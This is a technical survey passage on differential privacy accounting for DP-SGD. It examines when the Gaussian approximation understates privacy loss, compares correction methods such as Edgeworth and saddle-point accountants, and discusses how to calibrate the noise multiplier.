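Different parts of the distribution determine ε in short and long runs. In a short run, ε depends on rare large losses, which the formula underestimates. In a very long run, it depends mainly on the mean loss, which outgrows the spread. The formula sets the mean loss per step at p²v/2, with v = e^{1/σ²} − 1, but the logarithm in the privacy loss compresses large likelihood ratios, so the true mean is lower. To leading order, it is lower by a fraction pR/3, where R = v(v + 3). This fraction is 0.6% here. As T grows with p and σ fixed, the relative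 error therefore passes through zero and settles at a small overestimate.

*Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* treats repeating one fixed step as a separate, large-deviations regime. In this regime, the attacker's false negative rate at any fixed false positive rate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

### The change of sign in published runs

The MNIST experiments of Bu and colleagues give some evidence of the reversal. If a run were exactly μ-GDP, the moments accountant's inequality, with the best choice of λ, would return

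ε = μ²/2 + μ√(2 ln(1/δ)).

Comparing this value with the one the accountant returned shows whether the run's moments are larger or smaller than those of a Gaussian with the formula's μ.

| σ | ε from the moments accountant if the run were Gaussian | ε it actually returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 2.92 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 6.08 | 7.10 |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 13.3 |
| 0.55 | 17.1 | 18.7 |
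| 0.5 | 34.4 | 32.4 |

The reported value is higher than the Gaussian one in the first five runs, as expected if the formula's μ is too small for the tail. It is lower in the sixth run, where μ = 4.78.

This is suggestive but not proof. The inequality depends on moments, not directly on δ. An accountant that tries only a limited set of λ also returns a slightly high answer, which could explain a small excess in the first rows but not the deficit in the last. Both σ and the number of epochs change from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of training length.

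Our own unpublished calculations show that the formula overstates the privacy loss of the sixth run. Numerical integration gives a mean one-step loss of 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with the person present, whereas the formula assumes 4.88 × 10⁻⁴. Over the 23,400 steps, the mean loss is 7.1 instead of 11.4. We can also tighten the moments accountant's bound, while keeping it valid, by multiplying e^{λ(Y−ε)} by the smallest constant that keeps it above (1 − e^{ε−Y})₊, as Bok does. At λ = 0.75 the constant is 0.30, and the resulting upper bound is ε = 30.8, slightly below the formula's 31.1. An estimate from the first four moments of the loss puts the true ε near 28.

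The reversal has little practical value because it occurs only after μ passes about 4, and Dong and colleagues already call μ = 3 basically non-private.

### Batches that shrink as 1/√T

The limit theorem describes runs in which p√T stays constant, so a run with four times as many steps has half the batch size and twice as many epochs. The formula's μ does not change, and the shortfall in ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

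With σ = 0.8, T = 10,000 and p = 0.001, the formula gives ε = 0.70 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the true value is 0.80. With the same σ and δ but a million steps and p = 0.0001, the formula still gives 0.70, and the third-moment correction gives an estimate of about 0.71 for the true value. The second run takes 100 epochs instead of 10 and uses batches a tenth of the size. Few people would choose such a schedule for its own sake, so the theorem's sequence of runs is better read as a mathematical device than as a description of how training gets longer.

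Bok plots this convergence for fixed-size batches, lowering p as T grows so that Tp² stays equal to a constant ν. He shows δ on a logarithmic scale, which makes the tail visible. The finite-T bounds from both numerical and Rényi accountants approach their limits as T increases.

The two limits differ, however. At σ = 2, the numerical accountants' bound approaches the privacy profile of a Gaussian test with μ² = 2.92ν. The Rényi bound falls at large ε at least as fast as if μ² were 2.14ν, so it eventually guarantees a smaller δ. The Gaussian limit in this setting therefore describes only the numerical accountants' bound, and the algorithm's actual privacy is better. With Poisson sampling, the worst-case pair is exact, so the limit describes the algorithm itself.

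A limit of this kind is useful for working out how quantities scale. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) study training in which an observer can count the contributions to each batch. They hide the count by adding a random number of empty contributions. Under the simplifying assumptions of the central limit theorem, the χ²-divergence of a single step controls the privacy loss from releasing the counts, which they use to estimate how many empty contributions are needed. They use numerical accounting for the privacy losses they report. They find that, with a well-chosen distribution, the overhead is below 1% once the expected number of empty contributions equals the standard deviation of the batch size.

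### Same number of epochs, smaller batches

A run can also take more steps by splitting the same data into smaller batches. With E epochs, p = E/T, so μ = E√(v/T), which goes to 0 as T grows. Under the formula, any fixed σ therefore gives almost perfect privacy if the batches are small enough.

At low noise, the tail of the privacy loss distribution approaches the Gaussian slowly as training gets longer. The next table is for a single epoch with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Its lower bounds on the true ε come from an attacker who answers "present" if any step's output exceeds 3 times the clipping bound in the direction of the person's gradient.

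| T | ε from the formula | True ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.069 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.019 | 0.022 |

In this attack, when the person is present, at least one step that includes them exceeds 3 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for any T, because on average the person still enters one batch. Only the probability of a false alarm from the other steps grows with T, by about 10⁻⁹ per step. At T = 10,000 it reaches 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the definition of differential privacy then requires e^ε to be at least 3.2.

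Cutting the batch size to a tenth divides the formula's ε by more than three. But a large loss in a single step falls by only log 10, or 2.3, because it is roughly log(pW), where W is the likelihood ratio for a step that includes the person. Even after this reduction, such losses dominate the tail at δ = 10⁻⁵ in the first three rows. Between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, the formula's ε is too low by a factor of at least three to five.

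For a fixed δ, the formula eventually becomes accurate, because its relative error depends on the skewness of the total loss, which falls as 1/√T. At σ = 0.5, however, this takes millions of steps. The formula can be badly wrong in this case, where its tiny ε makes it most tempting to use.

### More steps, more noise

The formula works best when users fix a target (ε, δ) and raise σ to allow more steps, as most do. In the opening example, keeping ε at 0.88 requires σ = 5.98 for 5,000 steps and σ = 18.8 for 50,000. The estimated shortfall falls from 0.042 to 0.0039 and then to 0.0004, so each tenfold increase in T cuts it by about 90%.

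A simple expression for the error explains this. Once σ is well above 1, v is close to 1/σ² and R is close to 3/σ². Meeting the target then requires σ² ≈ p²T/μ², and the correction from the third moment becomes

Δε ≈ μ²(z² − μ²)/(2pT).

The error depends only on the target and on pT, the number of epochs.

Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, prove a limit theorem for this case. They hold p, ε and δ fixed and let T grow. Their argument has three steps:

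1. The variance σ² has to grow at least in proportion to T. Otherwise the mean privacy loss grows without limit and the guarantee eventually fails.
2. In the worst case, a step releases 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, plus noise. As σ grows, this becomes hard to distinguish from a step that always releases p, plus the same noise. The total variation distance between the two full runs, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, goes to 0.
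3. Always releasing p with noise σ is equivalent to releasing 1 with noise σ/p, which is plain Gaussian noise without sampling.

The ratio of the noise needed with sampling to p times the noise needed without it therefore approaches 1. So the rule that sampling turns a step's μ into pμ is correct in this limit, though wrong in general. The theorem of Bu and colleagues does not cover this result because it keeps σ fixed and lets p shrink.

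Räisä and colleagues also computed the required noise with Google's numerical accountant at δ = 10⁻⁵. In every setting they plotted, σ/p approached its limit from above and was furthest from it when p was smallest. A finite run therefore needs more noise than using the limit would give. σ/p converged faster for small ε, which they attribute to the larger noise making it harder to tell whether the person was in the batch.

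The theorem bounds the error in δ by 1 + e^ε times the total variation distance. This bound can be far larger than the actual error, so it does not show how accurate the limit is for a given run. For the image classifier with σ = 9.4, p ≈ 0.33 and T = 2,000, the method of proof bounds the distance by about 0.04, which is thousands of times larger than δ = 10⁻⁵ even before multiplying by 1 + e^ε. Yet the formula's μ for this run is within 1% of the best valid one.

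### How well any Gaussian can fit

The formula can be wrong because it gives the wrong μ, or because no value of μ describes the run well. The regret that Gomez and colleagues compute measures only the second problem, because their μ is valid by construction.

Their sweep over T also tests longer training with unchanged batches and noise, and the fit improved with every increase in T. Increasing p sometimes improved the fit and sometimes worsened it, and the two extremes suggest why. The fit is perfect at p = 0, where the run reveals nothing, and at p = 1, where the privacy loss is exactly Gaussian. It is imperfect in between, so the misfit has to rise and then fall as p increases.

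Gomez and colleagues prove that two trade-off functions at distance Δ have advantages that differ by at most 2Δ, where advantage is the largest difference between an attacker's true positive rate and false positive rate. The regret threshold of 0.01 in their rule of thumb (σ ≥ 2 and T ≥ 400) therefore means that the reported μ overstates the best attacker's advantage by at most two percentage points.

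Outside that range the fit can be poor even for long runs. For the single epoch with σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the formula gives μ = 0.073. The attack with threshold 3 has a false positive rate of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and a true positive rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, which a Gaussian guarantee permits only if μ is at least 0.33. A guarantee with μ = 0.33 allows an attacker an advantage of up to 13%, but the χ²-divergence of the whole run limits the true advantage to at most 3.7%. By the inequality of Gomez and colleagues, the regret is therefore at least 0.047.

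A small μ fits the middle of this run's trade-off function, but fitting the tail requires a much larger μ, so no single value fits both.

### Limits that are not Gaussian

If one step can contribute a large part of the total loss, the natural limit is not a normal distribution. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* derives the limit for a run of n steps, assuming that every step has the same trade-off function f_n, that no output reveals with certainty whether the person's data was included, and that the trade-off function of the full run converges as n grows. The limiting loss then combines a normal part with random jumps, which may vary in size and occur at Poisson rates. The proof treats the total loss as a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms and applies the classical theorem on the possible limits of such sums.

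In the simplest example with jumps, each of n steps outputs 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is λ₁/n if the person is absent and λ₂/n if they are present. The attacker's best test counts the ones, and as n grows this count approaches a Poisson distribution with mean λ₁ or λ₂. Running more steps does not make the test Gaussian, because a 1 becomes rarer at each step but remains equally strong evidence.

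The limit is Gaussian if, for any fixed level, the probability that some step's loss exceeds it goes to 0. DP-SGD with fixed σ and constant p√T meets this condition, but at a finite T that probability can still be much larger than δ. In the single epoch with σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, some step produces a loss above 0.5 with probability about 7 × 10⁻⁴ when the person is present. This barely affects the middle of the distribution, but it is 70 times a δ of 10⁻⁵.

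The Gaussian approximation no longer applies to DP-SGD if the noise falls too far as the number of steps grows. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* considers one epoch of M steps with p = 1/M, and proves that the trade-off function cannot come arbitrarily close to that of random guessing unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M). This threshold falls slowly, from 0.27 for a thousand steps to 0.19 for a million.

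At this noise level, a step that includes the person has a median likelihood ratio W of M. Then pW is 1, and the loss from that one step is about log 2, however large M is. A Gaussian limit requires single-step losses to become negligible as M grows, so it does not hold here. The formula gives μ ≈ √M, or about 32 for a thousand steps, which would mean essentially no privacy. But with probability (1 − 1/M)^M, about 37%, the person never enters a batch, and the output does not depend on their data.

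## Approximations that correct or bound the error

A numerical accountant gives the exact ε of a run, but it takes more computation than a formula and does not show how p, σ and T affect the result. Several methods keep a closed or nearly closed formula and correct the Gaussian approximation in the tail. Some of them give estimates, which can still understate the privacy loss, while others give guarantees that hold for the specific run.

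The run with σ = 2, p = 0.02 and T = 500 is a convenient test because the Fourier accountant gave δ = 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ for it at ε = 1. The other values in the table come from applying each method's formulas to this run.

| Method | δ at ε = 1 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formula | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | estimate |
| Berry–Esseen bound | 0.05 | guarantee |
| First-order Edgeworth accountant | about 5 × 10⁻⁶ | estimate |
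| Saddle-point accountant | 2.84 × 10⁻⁶ | estimate |
| Saddle-point accountant plus its error term | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | guarantee |
| Fourier accountant | 2.85 × 10⁻⁶ | exact |

### Adding the Berry–Esseen error

The Berry–Esseen theorem turns the limit theorem into a guarantee for a finite run. One computes δ as if the total loss were normal with its true mean and variance, then adds the largest error that the normal approximation can make:

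δ(ε) ≤ δ_normal(ε) + 0.4748 ρ/√T.

The calculation needs only the moments of a single step, so it takes the same time for any T.

The added term does not depend on ε. In the test run, ρ is 2.33 and the term is 0.05, so δ is still 0.05 after ε is raised from 1 to 20. Even at σ = 2, lowering the term to 10⁻⁵ would take about 12 billion steps.

The theorem is more useful when δ can be large. Van Dijk and Ertan use it to derive a closed-form guarantee for random allocation, where each example enters exactly one of an epoch's M batches and the epoch's likelihood ratio is an average of M copies of W. The central limit theorem then applies to the average itself, whose standard deviation is about

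μ = √((e^{1/σ²} − 1)/M).

This equals the μ that the Gaussian formula gives for one epoch of Poisson sampling with p = 1/M and T = M.

For one epoch, they prove that the trade-off function satisfies f(α) ≥ 1 − α − δ at every false positive rate α, where, up to smaller terms,

δ = 0.95 ρ/√M + μ/√(2π).

The first term, which is twice the Berry–Esseen error, dominates. The theorem requires σ to be at least √(3/ln M). It gives a lower bound on the trade-off curve of an actual run, whereas the plain limit gives only a curve that the run's curve approaches.

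Under this guarantee, an attacker's true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by at most δ. Guaranteeing δ = 0.01 requires 59,000 batches per epoch at σ = 2, 430,000 at σ = 1 and 1.6 billion at σ = 0.5. The exact δ at ε = 0 is close to the second term alone, which is 0.0008 for the run with σ = 1.

Van Dijk and Ertan describe δ = 0.01 as a meaningful guarantee, and it does limit the average success of an attack. But it is far above 1/N for the run with σ = 1, which needs at least 4.3 million examples to keep the noise in each averaged gradient below a tenth of the clipping bound. With that many examples, a δ below 1/N would have to be under 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

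The bound worsens quickly with longer training. Over E epochs the guarantee becomes (1 − δ)^E − α, so the allowance grows almost in proportion to E, while the true loss grows like √E. The number of batches needed grows like 1/δ². For 100 epochs at σ = 1, a slightly looser version of the formula requires 11 billion batches per epoch and more than 100 billion examples.

A second theorem in the same paper recovers the √E growth by replacing the Berry–Esseen theorem with a finer expansion. It shows that, for c²M epochs, the trade-off function is in the limit at least G_μ with μ = c√(e^{1/σ²} − 1), the same curve as for Poisson sampling. The theorem does not specify how fast the remaining error goes to zero, so for a run of a given length the result is again an estimate. The paper leaves an explicit rate as an open problem.

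### Adding the missing skewness

The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation without calculating it. An Edgeworth expansion calculates the largest part of the error and corrects for it. If S is the total loss minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, the first-order expansion is

Pr[S ≤ x] ≈ Φ(x) − (λ/6)(x² − 1)φ(x),

where λ is the skewness of the total loss. The correction is zero one standard deviation from the mean and grows relative to the normal tail further out. In the test run λ is about 0.08, and a loss of 1 lies 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. The correction raises the probability of exceeding it from 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵.

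The second-order expansion adds terms for the fourth moment and for the square of the skewness. At a fixed x, the error of an order-k expansion shrinks like T^{−(k+1)/2}, and the normal approximation is the case k = 0.

Zheng and colleagues apply the expansion to the trade-off function. Let F be the distribution function of the standardized total loss without the person's example and F̃ the one with it. Then the trade-off function is exactly

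f(α) = F̃( (F⁻¹(1 − α) − d) · r ),

where d is the distance between the two mean losses, in standard deviations of the loss without the example, and r is the ratio of that standard deviation to the one with the example. Replacing F and F̃ by Φ and setting r = 1 gives the Gaussian curve.

The method of Zheng and colleagues corrects all three simplifications. It expands both F and F̃ and keeps the true ratio r. For DP-SGD, r is not 1, because the variance without the example is lower by a fraction of roughly pv(v + 3), with v = e^{1/σ²} − 1. This fraction is 2% in the test run. Zheng and colleagues observed that the normal approximation performed poorly in such asymmetric cases. Their result is still an estimate, because they do not bound the error for a given T.

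Wang and colleagues compute δ(ε) = Q(Y > ε) − e^ε P(Y > ε) without using the trade-off function. Their approximate Edgeworth accountant expands each probability separately. It needs a few moments of one step's privacy loss, and its running time does not depend on T. In a test with p = 0.05, σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten epochs (200 steps), the second-order version gave an ε closer to the numerical bounds than the Gaussian formula or the Rényi accountant did.

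At small δ, the subtraction loses accuracy because δ is a small difference between two larger terms. In the test run, the first-order expansion gives about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the first term and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the second, so an error of 5% in either is almost as large as δ itself. The resulting estimate of δ, 5 × 10⁻⁶, is too high, while the formula's is too low. The error in ε is modest, about 3% too high compared with 5% too low for the formula. The expansion can also give estimates that are too low, and at low noise it breaks down, as the third-moment estimate does.

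### Bounds on the Edgeworth error

To get a guarantee, Wang and colleagues add a proven bound on the error of the first-order expansion. Their exact Edgeworth accountant interval moves both probabilities by their largest possible errors, once in each direction, and returns a lower and an upper bound on δ. The leading term of the error bound is

0.1995 ρ̃/√T,

where ρ̃ is ρ plus the mean absolute deviation of one step's loss in units of its standard deviation. Further terms shrink like 1/T or faster.

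The leading term still shrinks only as 1/√T because the bound allows each step to use a different mechanism. For identical steps, as in ordinary DP-SGD, Wang and colleagues show that an error of order 1/T is possible.

The general bound improves on Berry–Esseen by a constant factor. For σ = 0.8 and 10,000 steps, its leading term is about 0.027, compared with a Berry–Esseen error of 0.063. Both are thousands of times larger than a δ of 10⁻⁵.

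The factor e^ε amplifies this error. If ε is as large as log T, then e^ε equals T and cancels even an error of order 1/T. For DP-SGD, Wang and colleagues therefore prove a separate tail bound, of the form

P(Y > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−(ε + Tη)²/(8Tτ²)),

with constants η and τ that depend on p and σ. At large ε, it falls faster than e^ε grows, so the bounds remain usable there.

Their published plots of the interval all use δ = 0.1, with σ = 0.8 and p shrinking roughly like 1/√T. An error of a few hundredths is tolerable at that δ. They describe the intervals as conservative, and the plots don't show that the bounds would be informative at δ = 10⁻⁵.

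The method's speed matters most when a run combines a large number m of different mechanisms. Its running time grows in proportion to m, while that of the accountant by Gopi and colleagues grows as m^{2.5}, according to Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also found a long mixed run on which that accountant's program returned a negative ε. They suggest using the fast estimate to compare many settings and a numerical accountant for the chosen model.

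### Moving the limit theorem into the tail

The central limit theorem gives a good approximation near the mean of a distribution, but δ depends on losses far above the mean. The saddle-point accountant of Alghamdi and colleagues first changes the distribution so that these losses become typical, then applies the theorem.

The change is called exponential tilting. It multiplies the probability of each value y of the total loss Y by e^{ty}, for some t > 0, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the tilted loss Ỹ. Two facts make this useful. The tilted total is still a sum of independent terms, one for each step, so the central limit theorem still applies. And if

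K(t) = log E[e^{tY}],

the quantity that a Rényi accountant tracks, then Ỹ has mean K′(t) and variance K″(t).

Undoing the tilt inside the formula for δ gives an exact identity for every t > 0:

δ(ε) = e^{K(t) − tε} · E[e^{−t(Ỹ − ε)} (1 − e^{−(Ỹ − ε)})₊].

The factor in front is the Rényi accountant's bound. The original moments accountant replaces the expectation by 1. Newer versions replace it by the largest value that the expression inside can take, t^t/(1 + t)^{1+t}. The saddle-point accountant instead calculates the expectation, treating Ỹ as normal with its own mean and variance. For t it uses the solution of

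K′(t) = ε + 1/t + 1/(t + 1),

which puts the mean of the tilted loss slightly above ε, among the losses that contribute most to δ.

In the test run the solution is t = 16.3. Before tilting, a loss of 1 lies four standard deviations above the mean. After tilting, the mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so a loss of 1 lies near the middle of the distribution. Multiplying the factor in front, 5.9 × 10⁻⁴, by the expectation, 0.0048, gives δ = 2.84 × 10⁻⁶. The newer Rényi accountants would use 0.022 for the expectation, which makes δ more than four times too high.

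A second version of the method approximates an integral for δ directly and gives a closed formula,

δ(ε) ≈ e^{K(t) − tε} / √(2π[t²(1 + t)²K″(t) + t² + (1 + t)²]),

with the same t. It also gives 2.84 × 10⁻⁶. A third version adds a correction from the third and fourth derivatives of K. All three need K and its derivatives for one step only, so the running time does not depend on T. They also avoid the rounding problems that limit numerical accountants at extremely small δ.

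### How accurate the saddle-point accountant is

Alghamdi and colleagues compared their method with a very slow calculation of the exact values to 50 digits. With p = 0.01, σ = 0.65 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the relative error in ε was below 1% after the first epoch (100 steps). With the extra correction, the error was below 0.1% at 3 epochs and below 0.01% at 16.

In a comparison of δ values at p = 0.01, σ = 1 and 2,000 steps, the corrected version's error was orders of magnitude smaller for most ε than that of the Gaussian accountant, the moments accountant or the accountant by Gopi and colleagues. The Gaussian accountant underestimated the privacy loss, while the moments accountant overestimated it.

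These errors are measurements on particular runs. For a guarantee, Alghamdi and colleagues apply the Berry–Esseen theorem to the tilted loss. The true δ then differs from the estimate by at most

e^{K(t) − tε} · t^t/(1 + t)^{1+t} · 1.12 ρ_t/√T,

where ρ_t is the value of ρ for one tilted step. The last factor is the familiar 1/√T error, but the two factors before it now scale it down to about the size of δ. In the test run the whole term is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, about 30,000 times smaller than the plain Berry–Esseen error. Adding it to the estimate gives the guarantee in the table, 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. For a δ near 10⁻¹⁰, they calculate that tilting shrinks the error bound by a factor of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ as T grows.

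They plotted these bounds for p = 0.01, σ = 2 and 2,000 steps and found them tight. This run has the same p√T as the test run, so the Gaussian formula gives the same μ, 0.238. By the third-moment estimate, the formula's ε is about 2% too low here, half the shortfall in the test run, because p is half as large. At σ = 1 and σ = 0.65, the error bounds were much wider than the actual errors.

Tilting does not help when the tilted loss is far from normal, which happens at low noise with a small sampling probability. The run with σ = 0.8, p = 0.001 and T = 10,000 has an exact δ of 10⁻⁷ at ε = 1.19. The closed formula gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 23 times the exact value. After tilting, this run has on average about 0.2 steps with a loss near 5, so the total loss is usually small and occasionally very large, unlike any normal distribution.

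The estimate is conservative in this case, but the method doesn't guarantee that. The error term is about 10⁻⁴, forty times the estimate, which shows that the estimate is unreliable for this run. A small error term would prove that the estimate is accurate.

### Fitting μ to the exact curve

Gomez and colleagues keep the single number μ but fit it to the trade-off function from a numerical accountant instead of using a limit theorem. The smallest valid μ has a closed solution. An accountant's trade-off function consists of straight segments between a finite number of points (α_i, β_i). Since G_μ is convex, it lies below a whole segment if it lies below both endpoints, so only the points need checking. At one point the condition is

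Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α_i) − μ) ≤ β_i.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides and solving for μ gives a lower limit at each point, and the largest of these is the answer:

μ* = max over i of [Φ⁻¹(1 − α_i) − Φ⁻¹(β_i)].

This takes microseconds once the curve is available, and the whole procedure takes seconds on an ordinary computer. It loses the main convenience of the Gaussian formula, which shows how p, σ and T affect privacy, but the reported μ* is a guarantee and combines easily with others. For example, two training runs on the same data, each with μ* = 1.57, together satisfy μ-GDP with μ = 1.57 · √2 ≈ 2.22.

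For the image classifier with σ = 9.4, reporting only the fitted μ loses very little. The regret, which measures the distance between the reported curve and the exact one, is 0.1% for the fitted μ, 21.7% for ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone, and 20.8% for the full set of Rényi bounds. Regret is also the largest amount by which the reported guarantee understates an attacker's probability of error, over all prior beliefs the attacker could hold about whether the person is in the data.

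The method also works outside machine learning. Gomez and colleagues applied it to TopDown, the algorithm the US Census Bureau used to protect 2020 census data, and found μ* = 2.702 in a few seconds. An earlier analysis with custom code had taken more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors.

### Where a fitted μ is poor

A single μ has to cover the worst point on the curve, so it overstates the privacy loss elsewhere. For the run with σ = 0.8, p = 0.001 and T = 10,000, matching the exact ε takes μ = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁴, 0.22 at 10⁻⁵, 0.23 at 10⁻⁶ and 0.25 at 10⁻⁷, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.19 at every δ. Reporting μ = 0.25 would imply ε = 0.78 at δ = 10⁻⁴, where the exact value is 0.64.

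The required μ keeps rising as δ shrinks. With a tiny but positive probability p^T, every batch contains the person, and the attacker faces a run without sampling, for which μ is √T/σ. As the false positive rate goes to 0, the power that any smaller μ allows falls faster than the power the attacker gets from this rare case. In exact arithmetic, therefore, no μ below √T/σ is valid at every false positive rate. The fitted μ* covers the false positive rates that the accountant resolves, and 1.57 is the smallest valid μ for the image classifier in the same sense. μ* remains valid at any δ used in practice, but at low noise its value can depend on how far into the tail the accountant computes.

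Gaussian curves also fit some other mechanisms badly. If all that is known about an algorithm is that it satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, Gomez and colleagues prove that it satisfies μ-GDP with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)).

For ε = 1, the smallest μ for which pure differential privacy guarantees μ-GDP is 1.23. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most 2.7% of members under pure differential privacy, but about 14% under the Gaussian curve. In their own example of this kind, the regret is 0.058. An algorithm known only through a single (ε, δ) pair with positive δ may not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ.

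Gomez and colleagues recommend treating μ* as a complete description only if the regret is below 0.01. Otherwise they advise reporting the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile, along with the usual ε at a fixed δ.

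## Choosing the noise multiplier

People who train with DP-SGD usually start by fixing the ε and δ they want to guarantee. The dataset, batch size and training schedule determine p and T, which leaves only σ to choose. Calibration is the search for the smallest σ that meets the target.

More noise always lowers ε, so σ can be found by search. The Opacus function `get_noise_multiplier` starts at σ = 20 and doubles it until the accountant returns an ε at or below the target. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a σ that is too small and one that is large enough, until ε is within 0.01 of the target. It returns the upper end of the interval, so if the accountant is right, any error is towards more noise.

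The Gaussian formula makes the trials unnecessary. One solves δ(ε) for the μ that matches the target and then computes

σ = 1/√(log(1 + μ²/(p²T))).

If the accountant underestimates ε, calibration yields a σ that is too small. The model is then documented with an ε that it does not meet, and nobody can add the missing noise after release.

### The reduced-noise experiments

Bu and colleagues proposed calibrating σ with the formula to improve accuracy. They used the moments accountant to compute ε for a run with a known σ, then trained with the smaller σ at which the formula gives the same ε.

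In two MNIST experiments with p = 256/60,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier was recalculated so that the Gaussian approximation gives the same ε as the moments accountant gave for the original σ. For 20 epochs at σ = 1.3, the moments accountant gives ε = 1.34. The Gaussian approximation gives the same ε at μ = 0.35, and since p²T is 0.0853, the new noise multiplier is 1/√(log(1 + 0.35²/0.0853)) = 1.06. For 70 epochs at σ = 0.7, the moments accountant gives ε = 8.68, which corresponds to μ = 1.78 and a new noise multiplier of 0.638.

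The third-moment correction Δε estimates how far the true ε of the reduced-noise runs exceeds the stated value. At σ = 1.06 the correction is 0.06, so the true ε is about 1.40. At σ = 0.638 it is 1.3, but the correction is unreliable at such low noise. The saddle-point accountant, whose own correction terms change δ by only about 1% here, gives a true ε of about 9.5, 0.8 above the stated value.

| | 20 epochs | 70 epochs |
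|---|---|---|
| Stated ε | 1.34 | 8.68 |
| Original σ | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| True ε at the original σ | about 1.0 | about 7.1 |
| Reduced σ | 1.06 | 0.638 |
| True ε at the reduced σ | about 1.40 | about 9.5 |
| σ at which the true ε equals the stated one | about 1.09 | about 0.656 |

Most of the reduction in noise is justified because the moments accountant overstated ε in the original runs. In the shorter run, σ could justifiably fall from 1.3 to 1.09, and only the further 0.03 reduction comes from the formula's error. In the longer run, σ could fall from 0.7 to about 0.656, and the remaining 30% or so of the cut comes from the formula's error.

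These small differences in σ affect privacy unequally. At σ = 1.06, the factor e^ε is about 6% larger than stated, and at σ = 0.638 it is more than twice the stated value. At their stated ε values, the shorter run has a δ of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the longer run about 4 × 10⁻⁵, instead of the intended 10⁻⁵.

Lowering the noise multiplier σ improved accuracy modestly. Test accuracy was almost always higher at σ = 1.06 than at σ = 1.3. The network reached 95%, 96% and 97% accuracy after 18, 26 and 45 epochs at σ = 0.638, compared with 23, 33 and 64 epochs at σ = 0.7. The difference in accuracy was small by the end of training. These results come from one run per setting.

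Bu and colleagues also report that at ε = 4 the network reached 96% accuracy with the formula and 92% with the moments accountant. Each ε was computed with that run's own accountant, so the true ε is above 4 for the first run and below 4 for the second. Part of the four-point difference in accuracy therefore comes from the first run's weaker privacy.

Calibrating with a numerical accountant would have given σ = 1.09 and σ = 0.656, and probably most of the gain in accuracy. The formula's advantage over the moments accountant is therefore no longer a reason to calibrate with the formula.

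### Which settings are risky

The error in σ can be far larger than in these experiments. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD, has the kind of settings for which the formula is least accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports σ = 0.614, T = 100,000, an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, and ε ≤ 2.0 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a numerical accountant. The training data has 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵.

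With these values the formula gives ε ≈ 0.26, but a simple attack shows that ε is at least about 1.7. The attacker answers "present" if any step's output exceeds 4.9 clipping bounds in the direction of the example's gradient.

If the team had used the formula to target ε = 2.0, it would have chosen σ ≈ 0.39. The same attack with a threshold of 3.5 shows that the true ε at that σ would have been above 9.

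The next table compares this run with two others. The last column is the noise multiplier that the formula would give for the ε in the column before it.

| p | T | δ | σ used | ε from the formula | ε from a numerical accountant | σ the formula would select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.614 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
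| 0.1 | 512 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 2.93 |

The middle row is the run with σ = 0.8 and 10,000 steps from the earlier sections. The last row is a usage example from *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting* in JAX Privacy, a Google library for private training. For that example, the formula would remove about 2% of the noise, which many people would not notice.

Four conditions raise the risk that the Gaussian approximation overstates privacy. When σ is below about 1, a single step can produce strong evidence about whether an example was in the training data. A small sampling rate p and few epochs keep the total privacy loss small, so such a step stands out against the rest. A very small δ moves the calculation further into the tail, where those steps dominate. Large language models tend to combine all four conditions, since their datasets are huge and training uses each example only a few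 times.

Mild runs have large batches and a σ of several units. The two usually occur together because raising the sampling rate p requires a larger σ to stay within the same budget. The image classifier with σ = 9.4 and p ≈ 0.33 is a typical case, and the formula's μ for it is within 1% of the smallest valid μ.

A check by hand catches the worst failures. One step alone produces a loss of ε if its output reaches

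x = ½ + σ² log((e^ε − 1 + p)/p).

The chance that some step with the person in the batch gives a value above x is about pT · Φ(−(x − 1)/σ). For *VaultGemma* and the formula's ε of 0.26, x is 3.86 and the chance is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, some 60,000 times the target δ. When the chance is this far above δ, the formula's ε is certainly too low, but a small chance doesn't show that the ε is correct. The 70-epoch run at σ = 0.638 passes this check easily, although its stated ε is 0.8 too low.

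### What current software does

According to Opacus' *Privacy Engine* documentation, the main interface defaults to "prv", a numerical accountant, and also accepts "rdp" and "gdp". When called directly, `get_noise_multiplier` defaults to the Rényi accountant ("rdp"), which is safe but leads to more noise than necessary.

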